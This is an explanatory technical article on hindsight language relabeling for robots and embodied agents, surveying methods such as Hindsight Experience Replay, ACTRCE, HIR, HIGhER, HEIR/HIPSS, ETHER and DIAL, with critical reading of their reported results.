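# Hindsight language relabeling for robots and embodied agents

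## How a failed episode becomes a correct example of another task

Hindsight language relabeling trains robots and simulated embodied agents on failed attempts. After a robot fails to carry out an instruction given in ordinary language, a program, a person or another model writes a new sentence describing what the robot did, and training proceeds as if that sentence had been the original instruction. For example, if a robot told to put the green container in the bowl puts the tape there instead, its movements are a good example of how to "put the tape in the bowl". The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error.

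A policy is a learned rule, nowadays a neural network, that picks the agent's next action from what the agent observes. An instruction-conditioned policy also takes a sentence as input, so one network can serve many tasks. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the notation $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, g)$ for the probability of action $a_t$ given the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $g$. An episode, $\tau$, is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt, start to stop. The sentence the agent is given beforehand is the commanded instruction $g$. The relabeler is whatever writes the hindsight instruction $g'$ that replaces it.

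### Why an agent that always fails learns almost nothing

Learning by trial and error requires a score. The simplest is a sparse reward $R(\tau, g)$, which equals 1 if the episode $\tau$ fulfills the instruction $g$ and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to design it task by task, whereas a shaped reward, which gives credit for partial progress, can take a lot of work. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier project that needed a reward with five carefully weighted terms to teach a robot to stack one brick on another. Success labels are still in use. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), which describes a robot policy that learns from its own experience, derives the entire reward from one success-or-failure label per episode. The reward is minus one for each step, zero at a successful end and a large penalty at a failed one.

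The trouble starts when successes are rare. Reinforcement learning works by telling better attempts from worse ones, and a row of zeros offers nothing to tell apart. Group relative policy optimization, the method that Xu and colleagues build on, makes this easy to see. It runs one instruction several times and weights each attempt by

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \delta},$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\delta$ is a small constant. If all the attempts fail, every numerator is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. With a success rate of 1% and groups of eight, that happens to about 92% of groups.

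Recent results on robots are consistent with this. *SynthDemo-RL* (Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a model that reads images and text, on 57 altered versions of simulated tabletop tasks. The policy failed all 50 trials on 27 of them. After reinforcement learning with a binary reward, it had some success on 10 of the 27 and still none on the other 17. The 10 improvements are less surprising given that a policy that fails 50 trials in a row can still have a success rate of a percent or two, so a long training run will sometimes produce a success.

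Language models show the same pattern. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods. All four finished at zero on a problem that the starting model never solved, but they worked when the starting model was right about 20% of the time. Two of the methods estimate the value of intermediate steps, but they still failed on the unsolved problem because they received no reward either.

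### Hindsight experience replay

Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard algorithm learns little from this except that the sequence of actions does not score. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, and an agent that can pursue many goals could use that fact.

To make this precise they treat each goal $g$ as a test $f_g(s)$ on states, where a state $s$ is a description of the world at one moment. The test returns 1 if the state satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. They also assume a map $m$ that takes any state and returns some goal which that state satisfies:

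$$f_{m(s)}(s) = 1 \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

When goals are positions, nobody has to watch a failed episode to relabel it. Suppose the task is to move a box to a point $g$ in space. The test passes if the box lies within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of that point, $|g - s_{\text{object}}| \le \epsilon$. The map returns the box's actual position as the new goal, $m(s) = s_{\text{object}}$. This goal is always correct, because the distance from the box to its own position is zero whatever the robot did.

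After each episode, the agent stores every step twice, once under the original goal and once under a substitute goal, with the reward recomputed for the second copy. In the simplest version, the substitute is $m(s_T)$, the goal reached in the final state $s_T$. The second copy is valid because the original goal affected which actions the agent chose but not the physics. A push that moves a box ten centimeters would do so whatever the agent was aiming at. The learning algorithm must accept off-policy data, which here means episodes that the agent produced under a different goal from the one it now trains on.

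A toy problem shows how much the second copy helps. The agent faces a row of $n$ bits, flips one per move, and receives a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a random target. At 40 bits, the row has about a trillion possible states. A standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, solved the problem only up to 13 bits without hindsight replay, but solved it at 50 bits with it.

The team then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and to pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. The base algorithm alone solved none of these tasks, but with hindsight replay it nearly mastered all three, although half of the training episodes for the pick-and-place task began with the box already in the gripper. The obvious remedy, rewards based on distance to the target, failed on all three tasks with or without hindsight replay.

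The result in "Hindsight Experience Replay" on a single fixed goal matters more for language. Hindsight replay helped there too, and the agent learned faster still when its training episodes had many different goals. Language relabeling relies on this effect, in which practicing other tasks can speed up learning of the one task of interest.

### Why sentences are harder than positions

Much of this, including the test, carries over when the goal is a sentence. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Röder, Eppe and Wermter, 2022) replaces the distance check with a condition $C(s, g)$ that holds if the state is one of the many that the sentence describes. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why the map does not carry over.

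Many sentences can describe the same state. An agent holding a banana has satisfied both "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow". *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019), an early system that took its labels from the simulator, has a similar pair in "Reach a blue torch" and "Reach the largest blue object". *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) uses $\Omega(s)$ for the set of all sentences that describe a state. Every sentence in that set is true, so a relabeler needs some other criterion for choosing among them.

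The other reason is that no formula turns a state into a sentence. A box's coordinates are already part of the state, but a grid of pixels doesn't contain the words "blue torch". Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019) point out in *HIGhER* that there is no obvious map from what an agent sees to an instruction, and they trained a network on the agent's own successes to fill this gap. Somebody has to build or train a relabeler, or relabel the episodes by hand. Any of these methods can produce mistakes, so the equation $f_{m(s)}(s) = 1$, which held automatically for positions, now needs checking.

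Using the camera image itself as the goal would avoid the problem, but Chan and colleagues argue that no selection of pixels captures what different views of an object have in common. An agent can approach a blue torch from many directions and end up with a different view each time, while the instruction "Go to the blue torch" applies to all of them.

Near misses are also hard to measure when goals are expressed in language. A box eight centimeters from its target is closer than one eighty centimeters away, but Jiang and colleagues note that meaningful distances between sentences are hard to define, which makes partial credit hard to give. For example, the simulator of Röder and colleagues treats "reach", "touch" and "contact" as equivalent, and likewise "box", "block" and "square". "Reach the green box" therefore names the same task as "contact the green square", even though two words differ,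 but a different task from "reach the red box", where only one word differs.

The test described so far checks one state, usually the last. The final state alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent followed an instruction like "open the drawer without moving the plate" or "go around the table twice." Cideron and colleagues therefore extend the test from $f(s, g)$ to $f(\tau, g)$, which checks the whole episode, for settings where the agent sees only part of its surroundings at a time. The relabeler then takes an episode and returns a sentence $g'$ such that $f(\tau, g') = 1$.

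### The blue cube

Röder and colleagues give an example small enough to write out in full. A robot arm stands before two cubes. Told "reach the green cube", it reaches the blue one. Here is a three-step version with made-up distances:

| Step | Action | Stored before relabeling | Stored after relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gripper moves 5 cm left | "reach the green cube", reward 0 | "reach the blue cube", reward 0 |
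| 2 | Gripper moves 5 cm left | "reach the green cube", reward 0 | "reach the blue cube", reward 0 |
| 3 | Gripper moves 4 cm down and touches the blue cube | "reach the green cube", reward 0 | "reach the blue cube", reward 1 |

The two records have the same observations and actions and differ only in the sentence and the final reward. In hindsight experience replay, the agent keeps both, because the original is still a correct example of a path that does not lead to the green cube. A policy can learn from the new record through reinforcement learning or through behavior cloning, which trains it to copy the recorded actions given the observations and the new sentence.

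"Contact the blue block", "touch a cube", "move left" and "lower the gripper" are also true of the same three steps, but they are not as useful as each other. "Contact the blue block" means the same thing as "reach the blue cube", and including it helps if people phrase requests that way. "Touch a cube" would also have been true if the arm had gone to the green cube, so it carries no information about color, which is what the robot got wrong. "Move left" would have been true even if the arm had missed both cubes.

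Even accurate, specific labels don't guarantee better performance. In the hardest setting that Röder and colleagues tried, with 81 different instructions, the agent reached a success rate of about 0.3 when a program wrote correct labels, compared with 0.4 without relabeling. They ran only five trials per configuration, so the difference may be due to chance. One explanation they offer is that the policy might have acted differently if it had received the new instruction at the start.

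### What a good label has to do

A hindsight instruction must be true of the episode, include enough detail about how the result came about, and resemble what users will ask for. Meeting any two of these requirements does not guarantee the third.

As before, a hindsight instruction $g'$ is true of an episode $\tau$ when $f(\tau, g') = 1$. Xu and colleagues tested how much true instructions matter on a simulated task, "close the microwave", where their relabeling method reached 94% success. When they shuffled the hindsight instructions among groups of episodes and left the movements and rewards alone, success fell to 0%. Shuffling is a drastic test, since a relabeler in practice gets only some labels wrong. Sumers and colleagues found that the kind of error also matters, because labels that named the wrong object did more damage than labels that named nothing relevant.

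A label can describe the result correctly but leave out how it came about. If the arm had knocked the green cube off the table on its way to the blue one, "reach the blue cube" would still be accurate. The simulator in the cube example guards against this with a condition that isn't in the label: a touch counts only if it is light and leaves both objects roughly where they were. Other success checks are laxer. Kingetsu and colleagues excluded one task, opening a bottom drawer, because a plate and a bowl stood in the drawer's path. Opening it pushed them aside by roughly 9 and 15 centimeters, yet the simulator counted the episodes as successes. A policy that trains on those episodes under the label "open the bottom drawer" gets no indication that pushing the dishes was unwanted.

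The requirement that labels resemble real requests is the hardest to define precisely. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) formalizes it. Because people describe the same behavior in many ways, the paper models the teacher as a probability distribution over sentences, $\mathbb{P}(x \mid y, s)$, given the agent's behavior $y$ in a context $s$. The agent's score is the probability that the teacher would describe its behavior with the instruction the agent received. If the relabeler describes behavior differently from how the eventual users would, the agent learns to satisfy the relabeler's distribution instead of the users'.

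*Learn-by-interact* (2025) writes instructions for the finished work of software agents, then filters the results. It keeps an instruction and an episode together only if the episode accomplishes the instruction, each action follows sensibly from what came before, a human user might plausibly do such a thing, and the method is reasonable, with no needless detours. These criteria are close to the same three requirements, but the filter rejects clumsy episodes, while a robot's relabeler might keep them and describe the clumsiness.

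It is less clear how closely a hindsight instruction must resemble the commanded one. Xu and colleagues state that hindsight instructions need not come from the set of commanded ones. When told to close a microwave door, their policy started with no successes, and its failures earned labels such as "Put the mug inside the microwave" and "Pull the microwave door open", the second of which is the opposite of the command. Success still reached 60% by training step 60, while training without relabeling stayed at zero. Shared objects and movements seem to have been enough in this case. However, Xu and colleagues list overly generic labels among the method's weaknesses.

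The requirements also conflict. "Move ten centimeters left, then four down until you touch the blue cube, leaving the green one alone" is true and leaves out very little, but people don't talk to robots that way, and each added detail is one more thing the relabeler can get wrong.

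## Labels from a simulator or from the agent's own successes

Relabeling a failed episode requires the map $m$ that produces the new sentence and the test $f$ that computes the new rewards. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) notes that ordinary hindsight replay assumes both are available. A simulator can supply them because it keeps an exact record of where everything is, which a robot in a kitchen lacks.

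The earliest language relabelers used the simulator both to write sentences describing what the agent had done and to test whether it had followed an instruction. HIGhER kept the simulator's test but trained a network to write the sentences, using the agent's successes as examples. In *ETHER*, Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) tried to learn the test as well.

| System | Source | What writes the sentence | What tests it | Setting |
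|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTRCE | Chan and colleagues | Program | Program | Grid world and 3D game |
| HIR | Jiang and colleagues | Program | Program | Pushing objects in a physics simulator |
| HEIR | Röder and colleagues | Program | Program | Simulated robot arm |
| HIPSS | Röder and colleagues | Network trained on successes | Program that detects touches | Simulated robot arm |
| HIGhER | Cideron and colleagues | Network trained on successes | The environment's reward function | Grid world |
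| ETHER | Denamganaï and colleagues | Network trained on successes and a guessing game | Second network from the same game | Grid world |

### ACTRCE: a program as teacher

In ACTRCE, the relabeler is a program with access to the simulator's internal state. Chan and colleagues call such a program a teacher. The agent receives an instruction and acts until the episode ends. Each teacher $\mathbb{T}$ then gives advice $g' = \mathbb{T}(s_T)$, a sentence describing the final state. The algorithm recomputes the reward of every step under $g'$ and adds the relabeled steps to the replay buffer, the store of past steps from which the deep Q-network learns. If the agent sees only part of its surroundings, the teacher uses the whole history instead of the final state.

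There are several teachers because several instructions can fit the same state, and because the agent also needs examples of failure. Suppose the agent reaches a blue torch in a room with a green pillar. One teacher picks an instruction that fits the torch and gives it a reward of 1. Another picks an instruction for an object the agent did not reach, such as "Go to the green pillar", and gives it a reward of 0. The program checks first that this instruction does not also fit the torch. Chan and colleagues found such negative advice necessary for training. A plausible reason is that an agent trained only on positive advice could earn its reward by walking to any object, regardless of the instruction.

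Episodes in which the agent reaches nothing get only negative advice. The team tried giving these episodes the label "Reach no object", which was accurate but didn't improve performance.

The main experiments used ViZDoom, an environment based on the first-person shooter Doom. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and has 30 steps to carry out an instruction such as "Go to the green torch". With seven objects placed at random in an enlarged room, the agent with hindsight advice succeeded 80% of the time on its training instructions, against 8% for the same Q-network without advice. It succeeded 76% of the time on instructions it had never trained on. These figures are averages over two training runs with different seeds, which is enough to trust a gap between 8% and 80%, but not gaps of a few points.

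The gap was much smaller when the plain Q-network could learn by itself. With five objects, it reached 73% after 16 million frames, while the version with advice reached 83%. Halfway through, the figures were 40% and 69%, so on this easier task the advice mostly sped up learning.

To test how much of this is due to language, Chan and colleagues gave some agents the same advice as one-hot codes, which are arbitrary identifiers for whole instructions. The code for "green torch" therefore has nothing in common with the code for "green pillar". On the seven-object task, agents succeeded 80% of the time with either codes or sentences. On composed tasks, such as "Go to the red torch and Go to the pillar", agents with sentences reached 97% and agents with codes only 24%, while an agent that had sentences but no advice reached about 12%. There are many composed instructions, and a network given codes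 has to learn each one from scratch, whereas a network given words can reuse what it has learned about torches.

The composed tasks also needed a change to the environment. A final image of the agent at a pillar doesn't show that it visited a torch first, so the team added a small display in the corner of the screen with a picture of each object the agent had reached.

Advice mattered mostly at the start. When the teachers stopped after the first 1% of training frames, the agent still reached 73% on the seven-object task, and on new instructions it reached 66% instead of 76%. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the method would be practical with real advice. It could still be a lot of work for a person, since 1% of a 16-million-frame run is 160,000 frames, or more than 5,000 episodes if each step counts as one frame.

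### Whether to label the failures nobody wants

A teacher that describes whatever happened will sometimes describe outcomes no user would request. Chan and colleagues studied this in a nine-by-nine grid where the agent had to reach a square of a given color and stepping on lava ended the episode. An "optimistic" teacher gave advice only when the agent reached one of the colored goals. A "knowledgeable" teacher also labeled the bad endings, with sentences like "Reach red lava". Both versions included a "discouraging" teacher that gave negative advice.

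With three lava squares, the agent with the optimistic teacher reached 83% success. With six, more episodes ended in lava, the optimistic teacher had less to describe, and success fell to 63%. The agent with the knowledgeable teacher still reached about 80% with six.

In a follow-up, the team gave agents only positive advice about undesired outcomes for 5 million frames, then switched to the optimistic and discouraging teachers. These agents learned to reach the colored goals much faster than agents that skipped the first phase, even though the two phases shared no sentences. They also had 5 million more frames of practice. Still, walking to lava and walking to a goal take the same skill in this grid, so it makes sense that learning one would help with the other.

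The lava experiment suggests that training on labels that accurately describe unwanted outcomes does little harm, at least in a grid where stepping on lava at most ends the episode. It doesn't show whether a robot should practice breaking plates under the label "break the plate", because a robot's practice can cause physical damage.

### Counting only what the agent changed

Jiang and colleagues used simulated scenes with up to five objects and sentences that described spatial relations, such as a red ball being to the right of a purple one. Many such sentences are true before the agent acts. If the relabeler used them as instructions, the agent would get credit for relations it didn't bring about. This problem barely arises in ACTRCE.

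Their method, hindsight instruction relabeling (HIR), uses only sentences that the agent made true. Before each push, the environment lists the statements that are false. After the push it checks them again, and the ones that have become true can serve as hindsight instructions. Using $f$ for the test, the reward for an instruction $g$ amounts to

$$R = f(s_{t+1}, g)\,\bigl(1 - f(s_t, g)\bigr),$$

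which is 1 only if $g$ was false before the action and true after it. This rules out one kind of true but useless label at almost no cost, provided that a program can evaluate every sentence before and after every action.

HIR trained the lower level of a two-level system. The lower policy carries out instructions by pushing objects. The higher policy works on a longer task, such as sorting the objects by color, by choosing an instruction for the lower policy every five steps. Because the instructions are sentences, one lower policy can serve several long tasks. Of the first three long tasks, the two-level system solved all three, while a Q-network without the hierarchy solved two. The lower policy performed poorly without relabeling.

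The team started from 600 instructions and paraphrased them into more than 10,000. The lower policy learned faster with the larger set, whereas an agent that read one-hot codes got worse as the number of instructions grew. Another agent received each sentence as a compressed code from which a decoder could recover every word. It completed about 6 instructions per 100-step episode, compared with about 21 for the agent that read the sentences. Both inputs held the same information, so the difference came from the form of the sentences, which reuse the same words.

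When the training set left out every instruction with "red" in its first half, the agent completed only about 8 instructions of the omitted kind per episode, compared with about 20 of the kinds it had practiced. Jiang and colleagues say the method is limited by its dependence on a supervisor that knows the true descriptions, and suggest that an image-captioning model and a question-answering model could do the supervisor's two jobs.

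### HIGhER: learning to write labels from successes

A successful episode comes with a correct label, because the instruction that the agent received is also a true description of what it did. Cideron and colleagues used this in HIGhER, first released in 2019 and revised in 2020. The relabeler is a neural network, the instruction generator, which trains alongside the policy:

1. The environment gives the agent an instruction $g$, such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". The agent acts, and every step goes into the replay buffer under $g$.
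2. If the agent succeeds, the algorithm saves the pair $(s_T, g)$, the final state with its instruction. Some pairs go into a training set and the rest into a validation set.
3. The generator trains on the first set. It takes a final state and learns to output the matching instruction word by word.
4. If the agent fails, the algorithm checks whether the validation set is big enough and whether the generator's score on it has passed a threshold. If not, the failure stays in the buffer as it is.
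5. If the generator has passed, it writes a new instruction $\hat{g}$ for the final state. A second copy of the episode goes into the buffer under $\hat{g}$, with new rewards.

In the pseudocode, the last step computes the new reward as $r(s_t, a_t, \hat{g})$, which assumes that the environment can judge whether the agent fulfilled a sentence the network has just generated. The abstract describes the relabeled episode simply as one with a positive reward. The difference matters when the generator is wrong. Suppose it writes "blue ball" for an episode in which the agent fetched a red one. If the environment checks the sentence, the reward is 0 and the copy becomes a correct example of failing to fetch a blue ball. If every relabeled episode gets a positive reward, the agent learns to fetch a red ball when asked for a blue one.

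The experiments took place in a 10×10 grid with ten objects. Each object had a shade, size, color and type, with 300 possible combinations. The agent saw only a 7×7 area in front of it, and an episode ended when it picked up an object or after 40 steps. The plain Q-network stayed near 10% success after 5 million steps. A second Q-network quickly reached about 40% with oracle labels, which a program built into the environment wrote from the simulator's record.

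HIGhER started relabeling after 1,000 successes, when the generator's accuracy was about 18–20%. Averaged over five seeds, the agent's success rate began to rise immediately and ended nearly level with that of the agent given oracle labels. The generator's accuracy rose to 78% over the same period.

Surprisingly, labels with an accuracy of 20% still helped. One reason may be that a wrong label can be partly right, for example if it gets an object's color and type but not its size. That would fit the team's separate finding that the agent tolerates a lot of deliberately added noise. The final success rate was about the same whether the team started the generator at zero, 1,000 or 2,000 successes. The threshold in step 4 was therefore unnecessary here, but Cideron and colleagues recommend it as a precaution, since a poor generator could do harm in other environments.

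A better policy produced more training pairs for the generator, whose better labels improved the policy in turn. The makeup of the replay buffer shows this effect. The following figures exclude episodes that ran out of time, which accounted for about half of the steps. At first, about 90% of the data came from failures. Once the generator was running, 40% was relabeled and 10% came from real successes. After 5 million steps, only 15% was relabeled and 60% came from real successes. As in ACTRCE, relabeling helped most early in training.

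### Where the first thousand successes come from

HIGhER needs successes before it can relabel anything, so it can't help an agent that always fails. In the grid, the first successes came easily. An agent that grabs one of ten objects at random will get the right one about a tenth of the time, which roughly matches the early data. At that rate, a thousand successes take about 10,000 pickups, which a simulator can run quickly. At a success rate of 1%, a thousand successes would take about 100,000 episodes. A robot that needs a minute per episode would have to run nonstop for more than two months before the relabeling could start.

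The grid also made it easier for the generator to label failures, because they resembled the successes it was trained on. An agent that picks up the wrong object in the grid ends in a state that would have been a success under another instruction. In most settings, failures and successes look different. For example, a robot that drops a cup halfway to the shelf may end in a state that doesn't resemble any success.

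Cideron and colleagues also note that the generator can't write instructions such as "Do not pick the red ball" or "Pick the red ball or the blue key". If an agent told to avoid the red ball ends up holding a green box, nothing in that final state shows that the instruction was about a red ball. They suggest that the generator might learn such instructions if it were given several successful episodes for the same instruction together, but they did not test this.

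### HEIR and HIPSS: from the grid to a robot arm

Röder and colleagues took both approaches to a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. HEIR (Hindsight Expert Instruction Replay) takes its labels from a program, like ACTRCE. HIPSS (Hindsight Instruction Prediction from State Sequences) learns to write them from successes, like HIGhER, but reads the sequence of states up to the touch instead of the last state alone. One recurrent network compresses the sequence into a summary $h$, and another writes the instruction one word at a time:

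$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N \mid s_0, \dots, s_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i \mid h, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

The states include the arm's joint angles, the objects' positions, and codes for each object's color and shape, so the network didn't have to learn to extract this information from camera images. HIPSS also relies on the simulator to detect when the arm has touched the wrong object, and it relabels only those failures. It therefore needs more outside help than its description as self-supervised suggests.

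The team used HEIR to compare three strategies for choosing which steps of an episode to relabel. If the arm touches the wrong object at step $t$, "episode" draws random steps from the start up to $t$, "final" takes $t$ and the steps just before it, and "future" draws from $t$ to the end. The touch gets a reward of 0, and the other relabeled steps get −0.9 instead of the usual −1. In three trials per configuration, "future" worked at least twice as well as "final", and "episode" came last.

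That order is odd, because the steps after a touch don't show how the arm got there. Röder and colleagues suggest that the later states are useful because they resemble the desired one. They also consider the result consistent with the original work on hindsight experience replay, which favored a strategy also called "future". But that strategy gave a step a goal that the agent reached later in the episode, whereas HEIR relabels steps that come after the goal. The two results therefore have little in common besides the name.

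The main experiments used the "future" strategy and a task in which the arm had to reach one of two objects. There were four settings, with between 9 and 81 instructions. The paper's table of average success rates has these figures for the better of two ways of representing words:

| Setting | Instructions | HEIR (program's labels) | HIPSS (learned labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: 3 colors, 1 shape | 9 | 82% | 84% |
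| Color: 9 colors, 1 shape | 27 | 41% | 37% |
| Shape: 3 colors, 3 shapes | 27 | 60% | 66% |
| ColorShape: 9 colors, 3 shapes | 81 | 22% | 40% |

For the hardest setting, the paper's text gives different numbers: about 0.65 for HIPSS, 0.4 without relabeling and 0.3 for HEIR. The table might average over all of training while the text describes the end, but Röder and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. HIPSS is well ahead of HEIR in both. However, the table omits the agent without relabeling, so the evidence that HIPSS beats it comes only from the text and the learning curves. Comparing the table's 40% for HIPSS with the text's 0.4 for the agent without relabeling would suggest that learned labels made no difference.

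The paper also concludes that the advantage of learned labels grows with task difficulty, but the evidence is weak. Color and Shape have the same number of instructions, yet both relabeling methods beat the agent without relabeling on Shape and fell behind it on Color, although HEIR started fast there. On the default setting, they mainly made training steadier. With five trials per configuration and one clear win on the hardest setting, the pattern could be due to chance.

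Surprisingly, a network whose labels were sometimes wrong did better than a program whose labels were always right. The HIPSS team's explanations include the greater variety of the network's labels and a benefit from noise. HIPSS had a validation accuracy of 70–85%, but this figure is hard to interpret because it counts individual words, so a true label can lose points for using a synonym.

### ETHER: doing without the simulator's test

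Denamganaï and colleagues start from the assumption hidden in HIGhER's last step, that the environment can test any sentence against any state. They first tried to get a test out of the relabeler itself. The method, which they call HIGhER+, writes a sentence for every state in the episode and rewards a step if its sentence matches the one for the final state:

$$\hat{f}(s_t) = 1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad m(s_t) = m(s_T).$$

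This test is unsound, as they acknowledge, because "pick up the blue ball" and "pick up a ball" can both be true of one state but would count as a mismatch. A more serious weakness is that the final state always matches itself, so if the relabeler writes a false sentence for that state, the test will reward it every time.

A second version added negative examples. For the states just before a success, the relabeler learned to output an empty sentence, since the agent hadn't achieved anything yet.

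ETHER replaces this with a guessing game between two networks, a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees an image and sends a message of up to ten symbols. The listener sees 32 images, one of which shows the same thing as the speaker's, and must pick it out using only the message. Random blurring, color changes and distortions keep the two from relying on exact pixels. After enough rounds, the speaker has learned to describe images, and the listener has learned to judge whether a message fits an image. The speaker then serves as the relabeler $m$ and the listener as the test $f$. The game uses images from failures as well as successes, so both networks can start learning before the agent's first success.

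The speaker and listener can win the game with any code that tells the images apart, so the game alone doesn't teach them to use English. ETHER therefore also trains the speaker on pairs from successful episodes, as HIGhER does. A variant, ETHER+, adds a training objective that links each word of an instruction to the images from the episode in which the agent received it. The idea is that an agent told to fetch a green key will probably see something green and something key-shaped along the way. This was usually true in the team's data, but for one combination, a blue ball, the most common object in view was a box.

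In the test, agents had to pick up an object of a given color and shape in a grid world, with a budget of 200,000 observations. The base algorithm reached 16.5% success. HIGhER+ reached 14.8%, and the best version with negative examples reached 18.1%. ETHER reached 27.6% and ETHER+ 27.2%.

The improvement over the base algorithm is clear, but better labels are unlikely to be the reason. Denamganaï and colleagues checked how often the speaker's message included the color of an object in view. The rate was 9% for ETHER, which is close to chance, and about 33% for ETHER+. In both cases, the speaker never named the shape of a visible object. The large improvement in color words from ETHER to ETHER+ made no difference to the success rate.

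A better explanation is that the game improved the agent's vision. The speaker, the listener and the policy share the layers that process images, and practice at telling images apart could have made those layers more useful to the policy. The paper presents the game partly as this kind of auxiliary task. No agent in the comparison played the game without relabeling, so the results can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

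The figures also don't show that ETHER is better than HIGhER as originally designed. The versions of HIGhER in this comparison ran without the environment's oracle test, and for a small fraction of the 5 million steps in the original experiments. ETHER replaces that test with networks, but they hadn't learned to describe the scene in English.

### Why later work stopped training relabelers from scratch

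The networks that write the labels in HIGhER and HIPSS learned English from scratch, using only the agent's own successes as examples. Recent work usually starts with a model already trained on language. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to write the hindsight instructions, and Xu and colleagues use a model that takes video of the robot as input, so neither method has to wait for the agent's first successes.

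Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) give another reason in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*. They work on agents that follow directions through buildings. Earlier researchers in this field trained "speaker" models to write directions for a given path, and those models usually learn from expert routes. If the agent wanders into a part of the building that the experts rarely visited, the speaker may be unable to describe what happened, and a general-purpose model has a better chance. The same argument applies to HIGhER and HIPSS, which learn only from successful episodes. This hardly matters in a grid where a wrong pickup looks just like a right one, but if a robot arm tips over a glass, the relabeler could have to describe an episode unlike any it has seen.

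## Labels from people and from pretrained vision-language models

Real robots have no simulator to record events, so labels for their episodes usually have to come from video. People can watch the video and write descriptions. A model can also score a fixed list of sentences against the video and select the best match. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video with text and answers in text, can write its own sentence.

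People can describe almost anything, in the words they would use for a request, but every extra label takes more of their time. A model that selects labels from a list needs a small set of human labels to learn from, and can then label tens of thousands of episodes with little extra human work. If nothing on the list fits an episode, though, the label it selects will be false. A model that writes freely needs no list and sometimes no labeled robot data. Researchers can change what it describes by changing the question they ask it, but it writes some sentences that no user would say.

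Much of the work on these methods added sentences to successful demonstrations, or to recordings that people made without any instruction, rather than to failed attempts. Good results on such data are only weak evidence that the same relabeler can describe a failure.

### People describing unscripted play

*Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Lynch and Sermanet, 2020) used about seven hours of "play", in which people remotely controlled a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons, and did whatever they liked. The recordings contained no failures because nobody had given an instruction, but they also had no labels.

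Lynch and Sermanet cut the recordings into about 10 million overlapping windows of one to two seconds. The last image of each window served as a goal that the window's actions had reached, so no one had to label these goals. People then wrote sentences for 10,000 of the windows. Each annotator saw a looping clip, along with its first and last frames, and answered "How do I go from start to finish?" Annotators were told to describe only the main actions, in words that would get another person to do the same thing, so "open the drawer" was better than a list of hand movements in centimeters. Their answers included "press the red button and then release it", "slightly close your hand" and "do nothing."

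A single policy learns from both image goals and sentences. An image encoder and a text encoder each turn a goal into a vector $z$ in the same space, and the policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ learns to copy the recorded action $a$ in state $s$. Each training step averages the error over a batch of image goals and a batch of sentences. The policy can therefore learn to move the arm mostly from the image goals, and it needs the sentences mainly to connect words to those movements. After training, the robot needs only a sentence to specify its goal.

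On 18 tasks, the policy trained on play reached 68.6% success from typed instructions, about the same as the 66.4% of a policy that received goal images. A policy trained on 100 conventional demonstrations of each task reached 20.0%. The amount of data explains only part of this difference, because the play-trained policy still reached 47.1% when its data was cut to the size of the demonstration set, about an hour and a half. On sequences of four instructions, the policy trained on all the play data completed 52.1% and the one trained on demonstrations completed 7.1%. The demonstrations also had human hindsight labels, so these comparisons reflect the value of varied play more than the value of the labels.

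Lynch and Sermanet report that less than 1% of their data needed labels, and 10,000 windows out of 10 million is 0.1%. Because the windows overlap heavily, these percentages understate the labeling work. At one to two seconds each, 10,000 clips add up to between three and five and a half hours of video, whereas 0.1% of seven hours is 25 seconds.

A pretrained text model can supply some of the variety that would otherwise require more annotation. With a sentence encoder trained on general text, success on the 18 tasks rose to 74.1%. On about 15,000 instructions with synonyms absent from the training data, success rose from 37.6% to 60.2%. The synonym test better measures how well the policy handles new wording, because about three quarters of the sentences in the main test also appeared in training.

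### DIAL: selecting from a list

DIAL (Data-driven Instruction Augmentation for Language-conditioned Control), first released in 2022, uses a small number of human labels to label a much larger set of episodes. In *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2023) started with 80,000 demonstrations from a real robot in an office kitchen. In each demonstration, an operator remotely controlled the robot to carry out one of 551 short commands, such as "pick water bottle". The dataset excluded failed demonstrations, so nearly every episode already had a true label. But these labels left out a lot of detail. For example, "pick water bottle" doesn't specify which of two bottles the robot took.

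The first of the method's three steps is to fine-tune CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into vectors and places matching ones close together. Annotators saw the first and last frames of 2,800 episodes and wrote two descriptions of each episode, 5,600 in total. The team then trained CLIP to match each episode's two frames with their own description rather than with the others in the same batch.

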